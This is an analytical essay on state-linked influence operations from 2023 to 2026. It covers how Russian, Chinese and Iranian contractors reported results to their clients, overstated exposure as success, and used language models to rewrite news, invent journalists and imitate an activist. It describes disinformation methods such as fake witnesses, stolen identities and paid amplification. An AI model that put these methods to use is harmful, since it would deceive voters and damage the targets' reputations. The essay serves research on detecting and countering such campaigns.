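Given the size of the electorate, the firm could plausibly claim little of such a rise. One percentage point at the 2025 German election was about half a million votes. If half of the planned comments were for Germany, the staff would have posted 360,000 there in a year, and each comment would have had to win more than one voter on average to move the result by one point. Polls could not have settled the matter either. To detect a rise from 20% to 21% reliably, a pollster would need about 25,000 respondents before the rise and another 25,000 after it, and would still not know what had caused it.

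The FBI agent was more generous about the firm's methods, writing that staff put their monitoring results into dashboards that tracked trends in public opinion and so measured the campaign's effect. But the affidavit describes no comparison group, so nobody could tell how much of a trend the campaign had caused. The firm monitored media organisations and lists of influencers, which named more than 2,800 people in 81 countries whom it considered useful and over 1,900 whom it considered hostile. Their posts show what prominent people were saying, which may differ a good deal from what voters thought.

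### Proud to be caught

In "Countermeasures by foreign agencies and organizations", a paper attached to the affidavit, the firm's staff claimed that Western countries were seriously worried by how effective the project was. They then listed 15 publications, including articles from *Le Monde* and *Wired*, a French government statement and reports by Meta. They cited Meta's description of the project as the largest and most aggressive covert Russian operation since 2017. They also cited the German foreign ministry's count, reported in *Der Spiegel*, of over 50,000 fake accounts that had posted more than a million German-language tweets in four weeks.

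The choice of extracts suggests that the firm collected these reports for some purpose other than learning what gave it away, though that would be a good reason to collect them. Most of the extracts concern the campaign's size, danger or persistence, and few would help a technician hide it better. None contains evidence that the campaign persuaded anyone. One extract, from Microsoft, describes celebrities tricked into recording messages that propagandists then used against Volodymyr Zelensky. Microsoft attributes this only to "Russia-aligned influence actors", so the staff may have been claiming credit for somebody else's work.

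In August 2024 an anonymous source gave about 3,000 of the leaked files to the German newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the news site Delfi Estonia. Thomas Rid, a historian of active measures, studied them and discussed them on the podcast *Making Sense of the Doppelganger Disinformation Operation, with Thomas Rid* (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). He found a spreadsheet of 163 press reports about the firm's work, and more than one report in which staff boasted of being exposed before giving any figures for what they had done. The staff had translated snippets of Western coverage, and sometimes the newspapers' logos, into Russian. The firm also made a promotional video for the Presidential Administration whose first sentence mentions Doppelganger, the name the campaign acquired through being exposed. Laine and Morozova (2024) describe a video in the leak in which Gambashidze takes off his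 sunglasses and sits down at a computer in a hoodie marked "Russian Ideological Troops", while captions advertise 300 media outlets and 20 think tanks.

The staff also claimed successes that nobody can check. FinChannel reported that the firm took credit in its records for a meme mocking Zelensky that Elon Musk shared on X, where it drew 86,000 reshares. If the claim is true, it is a striking example of an outsider spreading the firm's work. But Rid found the firm so careless about evidence that he would not accept its claims of credit as proof.

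### Whom the figures were for

In Rid's explanation, the Kremlin was the firm's paying customer and so its most important audience. Gambashidze had to show it results, but the effect of a covert campaign is hard to measure even from the inside, and the firm's engagement figures were unimpressive. Press coverage is easy to collect and looks like an effect. Rid compares two Russian operations of 2016. The military intelligence officers who leaked stolen Democratic emails could have proved their success with the headlines about the emails, even if nobody had ever identified them. The Internet Research Agency could not have done so, because it made few headlines until it was caught. A firm in that position has a strong incentive to present exposure as achievement. Soviet-bloc officers had a similar incentive, and Rid says some later admitted overstating their results to get money and promotions.

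Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, reached a similar conclusion from more than 3,000 leaked documents. They found that some Western analyses had overestimated the campaign's impact, and that the firm had used the countermeasures against it to strengthen its own position. A contractor's rewards can also far exceed the budget of any one campaign. Shekhovtsov, in *The Kremlin's New Contractors*, notes that Yevgeny Prigozhin, who funded the Internet Research Agency, won state catering contracts worth hundreds of billions of roubles from 2014 onwards. Contracts on that scale give a contractor reason to care more about officials' goodwill than about influencing German voters.

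Rid thinks frightened coverage gave the firm a real effect, because it made a company of little more than 100 people look like a major threat and helped it get money. "Deceive" is therefore a slightly awkward word for what the firm did. If the Kremlin wanted Germans to worry about Russian interference, a folder of worried German articles was fair evidence of success. The firm deceived its client only if the client wanted to win people over and took the coverage as evidence that the firm had done so. Kiriyenko had called the project impossible at the outset, which suggests that he was not easily impressed. Many of the leaked reports lack dates or addressees, so Rid had to infer from their style that they were meant for the funders.

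The same files also contain evidence of serious work. Rid himself puts 20 to 25 of the staff, roughly a fifth of the company, in monitoring teams. Militarnyi's *Journalists reveal Kremlin's disinformation contractor* gives the number as 24 and reports that they followed more than 1,000 opinion leaders in six languages every day. According to EDMO's *Confrontation with Russia leads to poverty*, the firm analysed Latvia's media and the people worth amplifying there before planning what to post. CheckFirst's *Influence by Design* found that the firm tailored its Facebook advertisements to events and quickly produced new ones after the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023.

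This shows that the staff knew what Germans and Latvians were arguing about, but most of it was audience research done before release. It would have helped them choose a subject, but not judge how the last post had done. The clearest exception is a proposal for the 2024 US election called "The Good Old U.S.A. Project". The firm planned to use targeted advertisements to watch Americans' reactions in real time and adjust later releases according to which group was "affected the most". The proposal describes a cycle of releasing, observing and adjusting, but the affidavit includes no results from it. Reactions to the advertisements would again have measured engagement, by showing who was interested or angry.

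Rid and his critics are therefore partly arguing about different things. The firm did study its targets and change its plans when platforms blocked its sites. Only its reporting of effects, for which it had little evidence, looks like salesmanship.

### Work reports written with ChatGPT

The Chinese and Philippine material comes instead from drafts that operators pasted into ChatGPT for help, which OpenAI read when it investigated and banned their accounts. The operators had no reason to write for Western readers, but they had strong reasons to please the people they were writing for.

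| Operation | What the authors reported | Likely readers | Sign of a change in later work |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sneer Review", China, 2025 | Timelines, platforms, upkeep of accounts | Superiors | None |
| "High Five", Philippines, 2025 | Statistics on its own campaign | The current client and future ones | None |
| "Cyber special operations", China, 2025 | Posts, platforms, lost accounts, widely shared posts, effects on dissidents | Police superiors | A reworded hashtag |
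| "Data Center Bandwagon", China, 2026 | Ways to reach audiences and keep accounts alive | Managers or provincial government clients | A plan for repeated testing |

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes a performance review written by the operators of the Sneer Review network. The review set out, step by step, how they had established the operation, down to logging in to each account to check that it worked. Their online activity closely matched this description. The results were harder to judge. TikTok displayed 199 comments under a video attacking the Pakistani activist Mahrang Baloch, and the network had generated 220 for it. Another video, which the network posted on both TikTok and Facebook, had over 1,000 likes on Facebook but no comments there. A reader of the review could have confirmed that the staff had done their jobs, but would have learned very little about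 Pakistani opinion.

Comm&Sense, a marketing company in the Philippines, ran High Five and used ChatGPT to write sales pitches and statistical analyses of its campaign for President Ferdinand Marcos Jr. The company said it aimed to flood the comment sections under news reports on Facebook. It generated several hundred comments on one report by the broadcaster ABS-CBN, but the post received some 23,000, so the company's share was a few per cent at most. Videos on its five TikTok channels received anywhere from under 100 to over a million views. A salesman could impress a client with the best of these figures without showing how typical they were.

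OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) contains the fullest set of internal reports outside the Russian leaks. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to polish regular status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The user's province alone had 300 operators, and the reports mentioned more than 100 tactics. According to one report, the operators had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts, under 0.3%, had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. These figures could be a confession or a boast, depending on how the author presented them, but a superior could work out the failure rate from them, which was not possible with the Social Design Agency's press cuttings.

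The same user's reports cover a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who became prime minister in October 2025. ChatGPT refused to help plan it, but by the end of that month the user was editing a report on its progress. By the user's own count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts within days. In November the operators replaced their main hashtag, an insult meaning "right-wing symbiont", with a version in more natural Japanese. One YouTube channel posted the same video under an English title, then with the old hashtag, then with the new one. By late November none of the three had more than four views, too few to show which wording worked. The revision probably came from someone's knowledge of Japanese, just as the Internet Research Agency learned about swing states from the Texan activist.

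Trial and error has a much better chance of working when operators want to silence a critic than when they want to persuade, because they can see the result by looking at one account. If the critic has posted daily for years and then stops during the campaign, chance is a less likely explanation than it would be for a shift in a national poll. The user's reports included claims that Chinese dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up altogether because of harassment. These claims could be inflated. Three of the accounts the user named as targets were still active at the end of November 2025, though X had restricted one of them. Officials judged methods by their potential as well as their results, and one praised a scheme to get an account removed with forged American court papers, although nobody had carried it through.

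By 2026 some contractors were describing a more systematic method. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers a private Chinese technology company that appears to have worked for provincial governments. In a report about Facebook, its staff recommended building trustworthy everyday personas, combining ordinary posts with paid advertisements, and repeatedly testing topics, formats and audiences. They gave as much attention to keeping accounts running, with backups and precautions against detection. The posts that OpenAI traced were on X, where most drew little or no reaction, and there is no sign yet that the staff had learned anything from trial and error.

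### What reaches the people who decide

The survival of accounts and sites is the measure decision-makers can use most easily, because a removal or block needs little interpretation and somebody has to pay for the replacement. It also changed operators' plans more visibly than any other measure. The Social Design Agency turned to mass commenting after platforms blocked its sites, and its plans for the United States called for "perishable" accounts that it expected to lose.

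Reports of engagement usually give a total chosen by the people whose work it measures. The Chinese police reports are the exception, since they compare the number of successful posts with the number attempted. The Kremlin receives evidence of media pick-up as press cuttings, which mix newspapers that repeated a story with newspapers that exposed it. Rid observes that the copied websites did not try to fool journalists, whereas the KGB had. Almost all the coverage the firm could hope to collect with that method was about its being caught.

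Hardly anyone who runs or funds an influence operation can see whether it changed opinion. The Social Design Agency's client could compare the AfD's rating with the target, but could not tell how much the firm had contributed to it. If one contractor shifted opinion by a tenth of a point and got no press, while another shifted nothing and got 163 articles, an official comparing their reports would find it hard to justify renewing the first contract. Choosing contractors this way would favour those who get noticed, even if every official sincerely wanted to change opinion.

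A second leak from the Social Design Agency, in 2026, fits this pattern. VSquare described several dozen files, including internal reports on planned and completed missions and screenshots of work chats, and reported that Presidential Administration officials oversaw the firm. Jukes reports that the files use the term "cognitive strikes" for vandalism and staged provocations meant to dominate the news. In one of them, people left severed pigs' heads marked "Macron" outside mosques in the Paris area. Journalists were bound to report it, so the firm no longer needed to be caught to get press coverage. No published document shows the firm giving this as its reason, and an agency trying to inflame tensions might have chosen the same method anyway.

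The firm was also planning for slower results. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes plans for a network of Wikipedia-style sites and sham think tanks, intended to shape what people and AI chatbots say about politics. The effect on chatbots is unusually easy to check, because an operator can ask a chatbot the same question every week and see whether the answer changes.

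The 2026 files also bear on Rid's argument because they cover the firm's work after he published it. His account of the firm's exaggerations, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", appeared in *Foreign Affairs* at the end of September 2024, by which time the European Union and the United States had both sanctioned the firm. If Kremlin officials had simply been fooled, the article explained in detail how. Yet according to Khodorkovsky, in *Projects 2026*, the firm was still drawing up campaigns against Europe and Armenia under the Presidential Administration's supervision, and still reporting to Kiriyenko. Officials may have dismissed an American professor's account of their contractor, but it seems at least as likely that they already had a rough idea of the firm's exaggerations.

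## Generative AI in campaigns: what was tried, kept and dropped, 2023 to 2026

The Social Design Agency paid people to write its comments. In September 2023 another Russian operation, which Microsoft calls Storm-1516, began using a language model, an AI program trained on huge amounts of text to write and rewrite on request. The model wrote articles for DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) compared the site before and after the change. The researchers had downloaded nearly every article before the BBC exposed the site in December 2023.

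### DC Weekly with and without AI

Until 20 September the site copied whole articles, mostly from the far-right American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state outlet RT, replacing their names with its own. After that date the model rewrote reports from Fox News and Russian state media. The operators did not always check the results, and they published some articles with the model's notes still in them. One note identified the model as OpenAI's GPT-3. Others described the text as cynical about NATO and American politicians, or as favouring Republicans, presumably because the operators had asked for that.

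The model also scored possible source articles for importance. A Fox News report on alleged abuses by the American tax authority got 75. If, as seems likely, the operators used these scores to decide what to publish, the model was doing the job of the KGB's Moscow panel. The scores were based on news value, not on what readers had clicked on.

DC Weekly published 22,889 articles between April and November 2023, about 94 a day. After it switched to AI, its daily output was 2.4 times the earlier rate. Output had dropped in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier part of the earlier period as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the AI's effect. They can't rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as the number of staff.

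It is harder to tell how far the site's range widened. The researchers used a statistical method to sort words into topics and estimate each topic's share of each article. They then calculated each article's entropy, which is zero for an article on one topic and rises as an article mixes several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, an increase of about half, although the researchers call it almost double. But entropy measures the mix of topics within each article, so a site that published 28 articles, each on a different topic, would still score zero. The change of sources is better evidence of a wider range. When the operators were copying, they could use only outlets that already had the slant they wanted. With a model, they could add the slant to a mainstream report or translate a Russian one, which let them draw on much more of the day's news.

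To find out whether the extra articles were worse, the team gave 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Readers of both sets agreed with the articles' main claims more than people who had not read them. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible either way. The published figures imply that the test could reliably detect only a credibility gap of about five points or more on a 100-point scale, so it could have missed a small loss of quality. Because participants were given the articles, the study also doesn't show how many Americans would have come across the site on their own.

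DC Weekly became notorious mainly for more than a dozen stories its operators invented, mostly about Ukrainian corruption, rather than for how much it published. The best known, a false claim that Volodymyr Zelensky had bought luxury yachts, spread to tens of thousands of social media users, including members of the US Congress. The rewritten news probably helped the site look like a working newsroom. After the BBC's report, the operators kept the method but changed the names, and within months several similar sites appeared, posing as news outlets in other American cities.

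### The 2024 elections

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters received a phone call in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them to save their votes for November. According to PolitiFact's *Not the AI election*, a New Orleans street magician made the audio in 20 minutes for $1. Steve Kramer, the political consultant who hired him, told NBC News that he had wanted to show how dangerous AI was, and that $500 had brought him about $5 million worth of press attention and official action. Biden easily won the primary as a write-in candidate, but nobody knows how many people stayed at home because of the call.

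The call stood out partly because nobody repeated it. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, and New Hampshire prosecutors charged him with 13 felonies, though a jury acquitted him in 2025. The fine and charges may have deterred other American consultants. Operators in Moscow or Tehran had little reason to fear an American court, so the law can't fully explain why they didn't copy him.

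In August 2024 Microsoft's threat analysts reported that nearly all the foreign operations they followed had tried AI-made content, but that many had since returned to simple edits, false descriptions of real footage and invented stories carrying trusted organisations' logos. This looks like trial and error, since the operators had tried both kinds of material and could see how much engagement each drew. But Microsoft described the shift only in general terms, so it is hard to know whether the AI content had failed or had just been more trouble to make. A forged BBC logo also has an advantage over a well-made AI image, because the audience already trusts the BBC.

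*A Nonpartisan Study of Deepfake Activity and Engagement* (Postiglione, Gortner and colleagues, 2026) is the fullest record of deepfakes from the American campaign. It covers 231 that appeared on social media between May and December 2024, most of them still images. Donald Trump appeared in 48% and Kamala Harris in 34%. The researchers compared the dates with those of 21 events, such as debates and party conventions, and found that deepfakes were most common three or four days before an event. They concluded that the makers were opportunists rather than members of a coordinated campaign.

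That timing depends heavily on one week. The researchers counted 149 of the 231 deepfakes on just six days between 14 and 20 August, and they link these to the Democratic convention. They date its opening to 21 August, but it began on the 19th, so the lead was shorter than they thought. A simpler cause may be Grok, the chatbot of the social network X. On 13 August X released a version that would draw real politicians in almost any situation, and users posted the results for days afterwards. Deepfakes from the week before the supposed opening averaged 22,809 likes, against 60,978 for the rest. One would expect that gap if ordinary users with few followers had made many of them, in which case much of the record shows people playing with a new product.

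The dataset does not measure persuasion, and most people who liked an image of Trump in an absurd situation probably knew it was fake. Bruce Schneier, a security expert quoted by PolitiFact, said that AI did not drive the two big false stories of the campaign's last weeks, about immigrants eating pets and about the government's response to two hurricanes. Daniel Schiff, who helped build a database of political deepfakes, thought that some deepfakes had nevertheless stirred up hostility between the parties. A fake can do that without fooling anybody, because it gives people a vivid picture of something they already believe about the other side.

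### Demand and distribution

The most thorough case against worrying about AI is *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, written for the Knight First Amendment Institute by the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan. They reviewed every use of AI that the magazine *WIRED* had recorded in the world's 2024 elections and found no intention to deceive in 39 of the 78 cases. For example, a Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis openly used a clone of it to talk to voters. They estimated that a fake similar to any of the other 39 would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by using a photo editor or a voice actor.

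Cheapfakes were also much more common. The News Literacy Project, which catalogued false claims about the American election, found that cheapfakes outnumbered AI-made items seven to one, and in Bangladesh the ratio was over twenty to one. These ratios depend on fact-checkers recognising AI, and fact-checkers are more likely to miss a good deepfake than a bad one.

Kapoor and Narayanan concluded more broadly that making disinformation has never been the main difficulty. An operator also has to get it in front of people, and AI neither makes that cheaper nor increases demand. People look for claims that fit their view of the world and examine them less critically, so a crude cheapfake can work on those who already agree, but even a polished deepfake will struggle to convince people who don't. Extra material mostly competes for the attention of the same partisans. The Internet Research Agency's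 Twitter audience in 2016, concentrated among strong Republicans, fits this description. Kapoor and Narayanan allow that their argument may apply best to polarised countries with close races, where voters already have as much partisan material as they want.

Kapoor and Narayanan's cost estimates leave out volume. A few hundred dollars is cheap for one fake video, but an operator who wants a busy website needs thousands of items. Even at $20 an article, commissioning 94 original articles a day would cost nearly $700,000 a year. They would presumably answer that publishing so many articles is pointless if nobody reads them.

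2024 may have been too early to judge how useful AI is to these operations. Most video generators of the time produced short, silent clips, often with distorted hands and faces. In May 2025 Google released one that added matching speech, and OpenAI did the same that autumn. Operators who gave up on AI in 2024 may have done so because the tools were poor, and could return now that they have improved.

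Kapoor and Narayanan rejected this objection, noting that people had predicted a wave of AI disinformation when OpenAI announced GPT-2 in 2019 and again when Meta released LLaMA in 2023, and that it had not come either time. Two failed predictions are weak evidence about a tool that is still improving. Their point about demand is stronger, because better video does not give an unknown account any followers. The objection also applies mainly to video. Cloned voices were already convincing in 2024, and judging by the DC Weekly survey, AI-written articles roughly matched the human ones by late 2023.

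The two sides make different predictions. If poor tools were holding operators back, those with better tools from 2025 onwards should have found larger audiences. If distribution was the obstacle, their audiences should have stayed small unless they found a new way to reach people.

### Operators who came back

Companies that sell AI models are well placed to check how campaigns use them, because they can read what operators type. *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations*, which presented OpenAI's first findings in May 2024, reported that the operations the company had stopped had gained no significant audience through its services. Ben Nimmo, who devised the Breakout Scale and by then worked for OpenAI, said in a radio story carried by LAist that operators were mixing AI-made material with their own. He said AI let them produce more and translate better, but they still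 struggled to get the material to people in a way that seemed credible. OpenAI has an interest in finding that its products do little harm, but its investigators usually publish the view counts behind their judgements.

Iran's Storm-2035 was one of the operations that tried again after a ban. OpenAI's *Operation “STORM-2035”* (2024) describes how the operators used ChatGPT to write articles of 700 to 900 words for five websites, some posing as progressive and some as conservative, and short comments for fake accounts on X and Instagram. The posts drew little or no engagement, and the operators asked ChatGPT how to improve it. One operator also asked for an article arguing that Microsoft's exposure of the operation proved that Iranian operations had more impact than Russian or Chinese ones. OpenAI never found this article online. The request suggests that this operator, like the Social Design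 Agency, treated exposure as an achievement.

OpenAI's *STORM-2035* (2025) reports that by June 2025 the operation was back, generating batches of comments in English and Spanish and posting them on X from accounts that posed as residents of the target countries. The comments had failed in 2024, but they were the cheapest part of the operation, and a manager who judged the work by the number of posts would have had no reason to drop them.

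Stop News, a Russian operation apparently run by a marketing company, changed more. It praised Russia's role in Africa, criticised France's and attacked Ukraine for British readers. When OpenAI first exposed it in October 2024, it stood out for its heavy use of AI-generated images. According to OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), it then returned with the same website brands but few images. VIGINUM, the French agency that monitors foreign interference online, also found that the images declined sharply after OpenAI and Meta published their reports. The operators seem to have cut back on the images because investigators had drawn attention to them.

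They turned to video instead. They had ChatGPT write scripts and translate them into French, and sometimes write prompts that they apparently gave to another company's video generator. They also used an AI-generated newsreader, made with a tool OpenAI could not identify, whose appearance changed several times in the first half of 2025. OpenAI found more and more operators using several companies' models, so an operator banned by one company can switch to another.

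The newsreader attracted more viewers than the Wolf News presenters of 2022, whose videos never reached 300 views. The Stop News videos on YouTube averaged about 5,100 views, and one on TikTok reached 63,300. The operation's main African account on X had 172 followers, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. Better tools may explain some of the increase in views, but YouTube and TikTok also show videos to people who do not follow the account, and the operators could have paid for views. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had reshared the videos or that the press had cited them.

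In 2024 OpenAI put Stop News in Category 3 of the Breakout Scale, largely because several British websites seemed to be carrying its material as partners. Later research by VIGINUM and others showed that the partnerships were probably fictional and that the operators had exploited technical flaws to add pages without the site owners' knowledge, so OpenAI moved the operation down to Category 2. If the partnerships were forged, they misled experienced investigators for a time and might well have impressed a client too.

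All of this favours the distribution argument, but OpenAI can study only the operators it catches using its products. An operator running a downloadable model on its own computers would leave no record with any AI company, and more capable operators have more reason to work that way.

### Borrowed authority

Three operations exposed in 2026, two Russian and one Iranian, focused on borrowing other people's authority for their messages. One of the Russian operations created the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with an address in Israel and a website registered in February 2025. The institute published reports attacking Western governments and a "sovereignty index" that portrayed Russia favourably. It claimed scholars such as Noam Chomsky and Francis Fukuyama among its experts, and listed at least three current and former experts of the Council on Foreign Relations,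 an American think tank. None of the three had heard of the institute, according to the think tank's *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

The institute's central deception did not require AI. OpenAI checked 36 of its articles and found that 34 were copied from work published elsewhere, sometimes under the wrong name. One, on migration policy, was credited to an Australian professor of food science. DC Weekly had stopped copying whole articles once a model could rewrite them, but copying suited a sham institute because the articles were real scholarship and read like it. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write posts promoting the site and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack.

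OpenAI graded the operation at the low end of Category 3. Most of its social media posts had few views, though its Telegram channels typically had between 10,000 and 20,000 followers. OpenAI thought the institution mattered more than its current audience because the operators could build on it later. That is possible, but a contractor with few views would also have reason to make this argument to its client.

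The Russian operators behind another think tank, the Social Research Center in Latin America, went further and employed real people. Al-Monitor's *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that OpenAI found the staff seem not to have known they were working for a Russian group. Like the local partners Prigozhin's people used in Africa, the staff have real identities, so platforms cannot expose them as fake.

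The Iranian operation, which OpenAI named "Bogus Bylines", invented seven journalists, most of them supposedly American, and offered their work to real publications. Between July 2025 and October 2026 it placed almost 100 articles in roughly a dozen outlets, and the pace increased after war broke out between Iran and the United States in 2026. According to *Iran's Borrowed Faces* (Mina, 2026), the operators gave ChatGPT a draft, had it compare the draft with a publication's guidelines for contributors, approved the revisions and then asked for a covering email to the editor. They also gave several of the journalists social media profiles, so that an editor who looked up a name would find something.

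One column, under the name Ervin B. Hoskins, appeared in the *Port St. Joe Star*, a weekly newspaper in Florida. It came through PeaceVoice, an organisation that had supplied the paper with opinion pieces for years. The publisher found the column thoughtful and did not check who had written it. The operators were deceiving readers about who was making the arguments in such articles, though, as Mina points out, the arguments themselves were not necessarily false.

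This case is the hardest to fit with Kapoor and Narayanan's argument that AI makes disinformation cheaper to produce but no cheaper to distribute. An editor decides whether to distribute an article by reading it, so a tool that improves the writing also improves the article's chances of reaching an audience. According to The Jerusalem Post, OpenAI said that AI had helped operators reach wider audiences with their content.

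The help was modest, though. One fluent freelance writer could produce a hundred articles in fifteen months, which is fewer than seven a month, and the KGB planted thousands of stories a year in Indian newspapers without AI. The model mainly gave Persian speakers good English and a sense of what American editors expect. OpenAI described the outlets as small to medium, and nobody has published figures for how many people read the articles.

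AI can also help operators approach people one at a time. Mina describes a case that the AI company Anthropic published in September 2026, in which an operator gave its model Claude about 8,400 Telegram posts by an Iranian activist and told it to imitate his writing. The operator then used the imitations in conversations with people who thought they were talking to the activist, so this operation, too, got its reach from someone else's reputation. An impersonator who had read all the posts might have done this without AI, but it would have taken much longer.

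The operators behind the invented journalists could learn much more from an editor's reply than from a count of likes from accounts they might have controlled. Editors were outsiders with no reason to flatter them, and each acceptance or rejection was about a particular piece, so the operators could have learned quite quickly which outlets would accept which kinds of article. The replies could not show whether the articles changed what readers of the *Port St. Joe Star* thought about the war.

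Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026) notes that one of the seven invented names, Michael Harrison, had already come up in March 2026, when Meta stopped an Iranian campaign. Even so, the articles kept appearing until October. PeaceVoice has since tightened its rules on AI-generated submissions, but such a rule does not require anyone to check that the author exists, so the operators could get round it by hiring a human writer.

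## The same operations return with better fakes: Storm-1516, Matryoshka and the war in Ukraine, 2023 to 2026

Storm-1516, the Russian operation that ran DC Weekly, has used both hired actors and AI. It specialises in videos in which an invented witness accuses a politician of something shameful. Since 2023 it has attacked politicians in Ukraine, the United States, Germany, Hungary and France. Matryoshka, a separate Russian operation, forges news clips. In Ukraine, Russian army units have begun to fake footage of their own victories. The two online operations have kept much the same methods while AI tools improved, so their campaigns can be compared to see what better fakes have added.

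### Invented witnesses

Darren Linvill and Patrick Warren, who study propaganda at Clemson University, noticed Storm-1516 in late 2023. New YouTube channels were posting videos of supposed whistleblowers describing corruption in Ukraine. The videos had similar scripts, and the same accounts promoted them. YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026), an unsigned article on an activist site, tells this history and reports that the French agency VIGINUM counted 77 Storm-1516 operations between August 2023 and March 2025, almost four a month. Of these, 35 attacked Ukraine's leaders and about 20 concerned elections in Europe or the United States.

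A throwaway account, or a stranger paid to pose as a witness, posts the fake. Websites that look like news outlets republish it as news, and then Russian state media, embassies and other Russian networks spread it. Staff can see how far each story gets along this route, which is more informative than a total view count. But the operators and their allies control most of the route, so only repetition by outsiders counts as breakout.

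The operators also pay for some of the repetition. Linvill, quoted in NPR's *Russia steps up election influence efforts in final stretch of midterms* (2026), said that Russian operators increasingly use paid influencers, who know what their followers want to hear. In 2024 CNN reported that an American influencer had taken $100 to post a Storm-1516 video in which supposed Haitian immigrants boasted of voting more than once in Georgia. At that price, the operators could afford to buy at least a day of the distribution that Kapoor and Narayanan saw as the main difficulty.

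According to YAC News, Storm-1516 grew out of the Internet Research Agency and took on some of its staff. Its video team probably works in St Petersburg, where it has repeatedly hired West African migrants as actors. The US Treasury found in December 2024 that Russian military intelligence had paid a Moscow think tank to run an AI server and more than 100 fake news sites. A year later Britain imposed sanctions on the think tank for coordinating support for Storm-1516.

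If staff did move from one organisation to the other, they went back to inventing events, which their old employer had largely given up after 2015. The new stories are harder to check because they are often set in private, years ago. A politician accused of abusing someone a decade earlier can only deny it, and a guilty politician would deny it too.

In October 2024 the target was Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice-president and a former Minnesota schoolteacher. In a video, a man claiming to be a former pupil accused Walz of sexual abuse. He used the name of a real former pupil, but the *Washington Post* found that pupil in Hawaii, and he said the man in the video was someone else. According to *Russian Propaganda Operation Hits Talarico with Fake Sex Abuse Video* (Sellers, 2026), one of the videos promoting the accusation got millions of views.

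About a week later the operation released a video of a man tearing up postal votes for Donald Trump in Bucks County, Pennsylvania. County officials called it a fake within hours, and American intelligence agencies and the FBI blamed Russia the next day. The operators still reused the idea before Germany's February 2025 election, with videos that purported to show ballot papers in Leipzig that left out the far-right AfD and someone in Hamburg shredding votes for the party. That December, the German government formally blamed Russia for the campaign.

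A fast, official refutation was therefore not enough to make the operators drop a story. They may have judged it by the views it collected before the refutation, or found it convenient because it works in any country that votes by post, but outside observers cannot tell which.

In Hungary, which voted in April 2026, the operation attacked Péter Magyar, the main opponent of Prime Minister Viktor Orbán. In July it targeted Édouard Philippe, a candidate in France's 2027 presidential election. By October, Linvill said, Russian operators had used the same tactics in half a dozen European countries in six months.

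### A stolen name in Texas

On 20 October 2026, a day after early voting opened in Texas and two weeks before the midterm elections, an account on X posted two videos in which a young man accused James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate, of sexually assaulting him at a San Antonio middle school in 2012. Talarico taught there from 2011 to 2013, and the account used the name of one of his real pupils.

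Fact-checkers at Lead Stories phoned the real man the next day. In *FAKE Video Shows Man Claiming to Be Ex-Student of Democratic Senate Nominee* (2026), he says he is not the person in the videos and that Talarico was a great teacher who never behaved improperly. He thought someone had taken pictures and posts from his Facebook page.

A stolen name makes an accusation easier to believe, because anyone who looks the accuser up finds a real person of about the right age who went to the right school. But the real person can deny the story, as the Minnesota pupil had done two years earlier. The operators knew how that had ended and still stole another name, so they probably care more about a story's first day than about what happens afterwards.

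According to NPR's report on that day, the accusation's spread depended little on the account that made it, which was created only in September and had few followers. Fifteen accounts that Linvill identified as bots shared its post at once. About 12 hours later, three accounts with large followings posted one of the videos themselves. Researchers had seen all three spread Storm-1516 stories before, and one had advertised for paid partnerships, though nobody has shown that it took money for this post. Other accounts then reposted the large accounts' versions in replies to politicians and journalists.

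Reports conflict on how many people saw the accusation. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) gives the highest figure, which comes from NBC News.

| Views | What they cover | Source |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500,000 | Posts spreading the accusation, by Wednesday 21 October | Straight Arrow News, quoted by Sellers |
| About 857,000 | One of the two videos, in 24 hours | The security company Alethea, quoted by NPR |
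| More than 1.3 million | A single post | NBC News, quoted by Meduza |

Some of the differences may come from timing, since a count taken on Wednesday morning would be lower than one taken that night. But the figures can't all be right about the same thing at the same moment, because one post cannot have more views than all the posts together. They also aren't counts of people. X adds a view each time a post appears on a user's screen, so someone who scrolls past it three times counts as three views, and bots can add more.

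X acted fairly quickly. By late Wednesday it had suspended the original account and one of the large ones, and the other two large accounts had deleted their posts. But MPR News' *Disinformation videos, likely from Russia, are exploiting real people* (2026), a report by the Associated Press, found copies still online a week after the release, some with hundreds of shares. This time private researchers exposed the videos. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which had publicly identified Russian videos in earlier elections, did not respond to the AP's questions.

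It isn't certain how the operators made the videos. Linvill said that Storm-1516 typically films a real actor and uses AI to change the face. The forensics specialist Hany Farid thought the Talarico video was probably AI-generated. Lead Stories ran the two clips through an online detector, which rated them 99.1% and 99.8% likely to be AI-made. Such scores reflect how closely a clip resembles the detector's examples and are not reliable probabilities, so the real man's denial is much better evidence.

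He called the video "very bad AI", and Lead Stories pointed to an oddly still body and lips that did not match the words. The flaws may not have mattered much, because someone faking a witness can choose an unknown person, and hardly anyone watching knew what the former pupil looked or sounded like.

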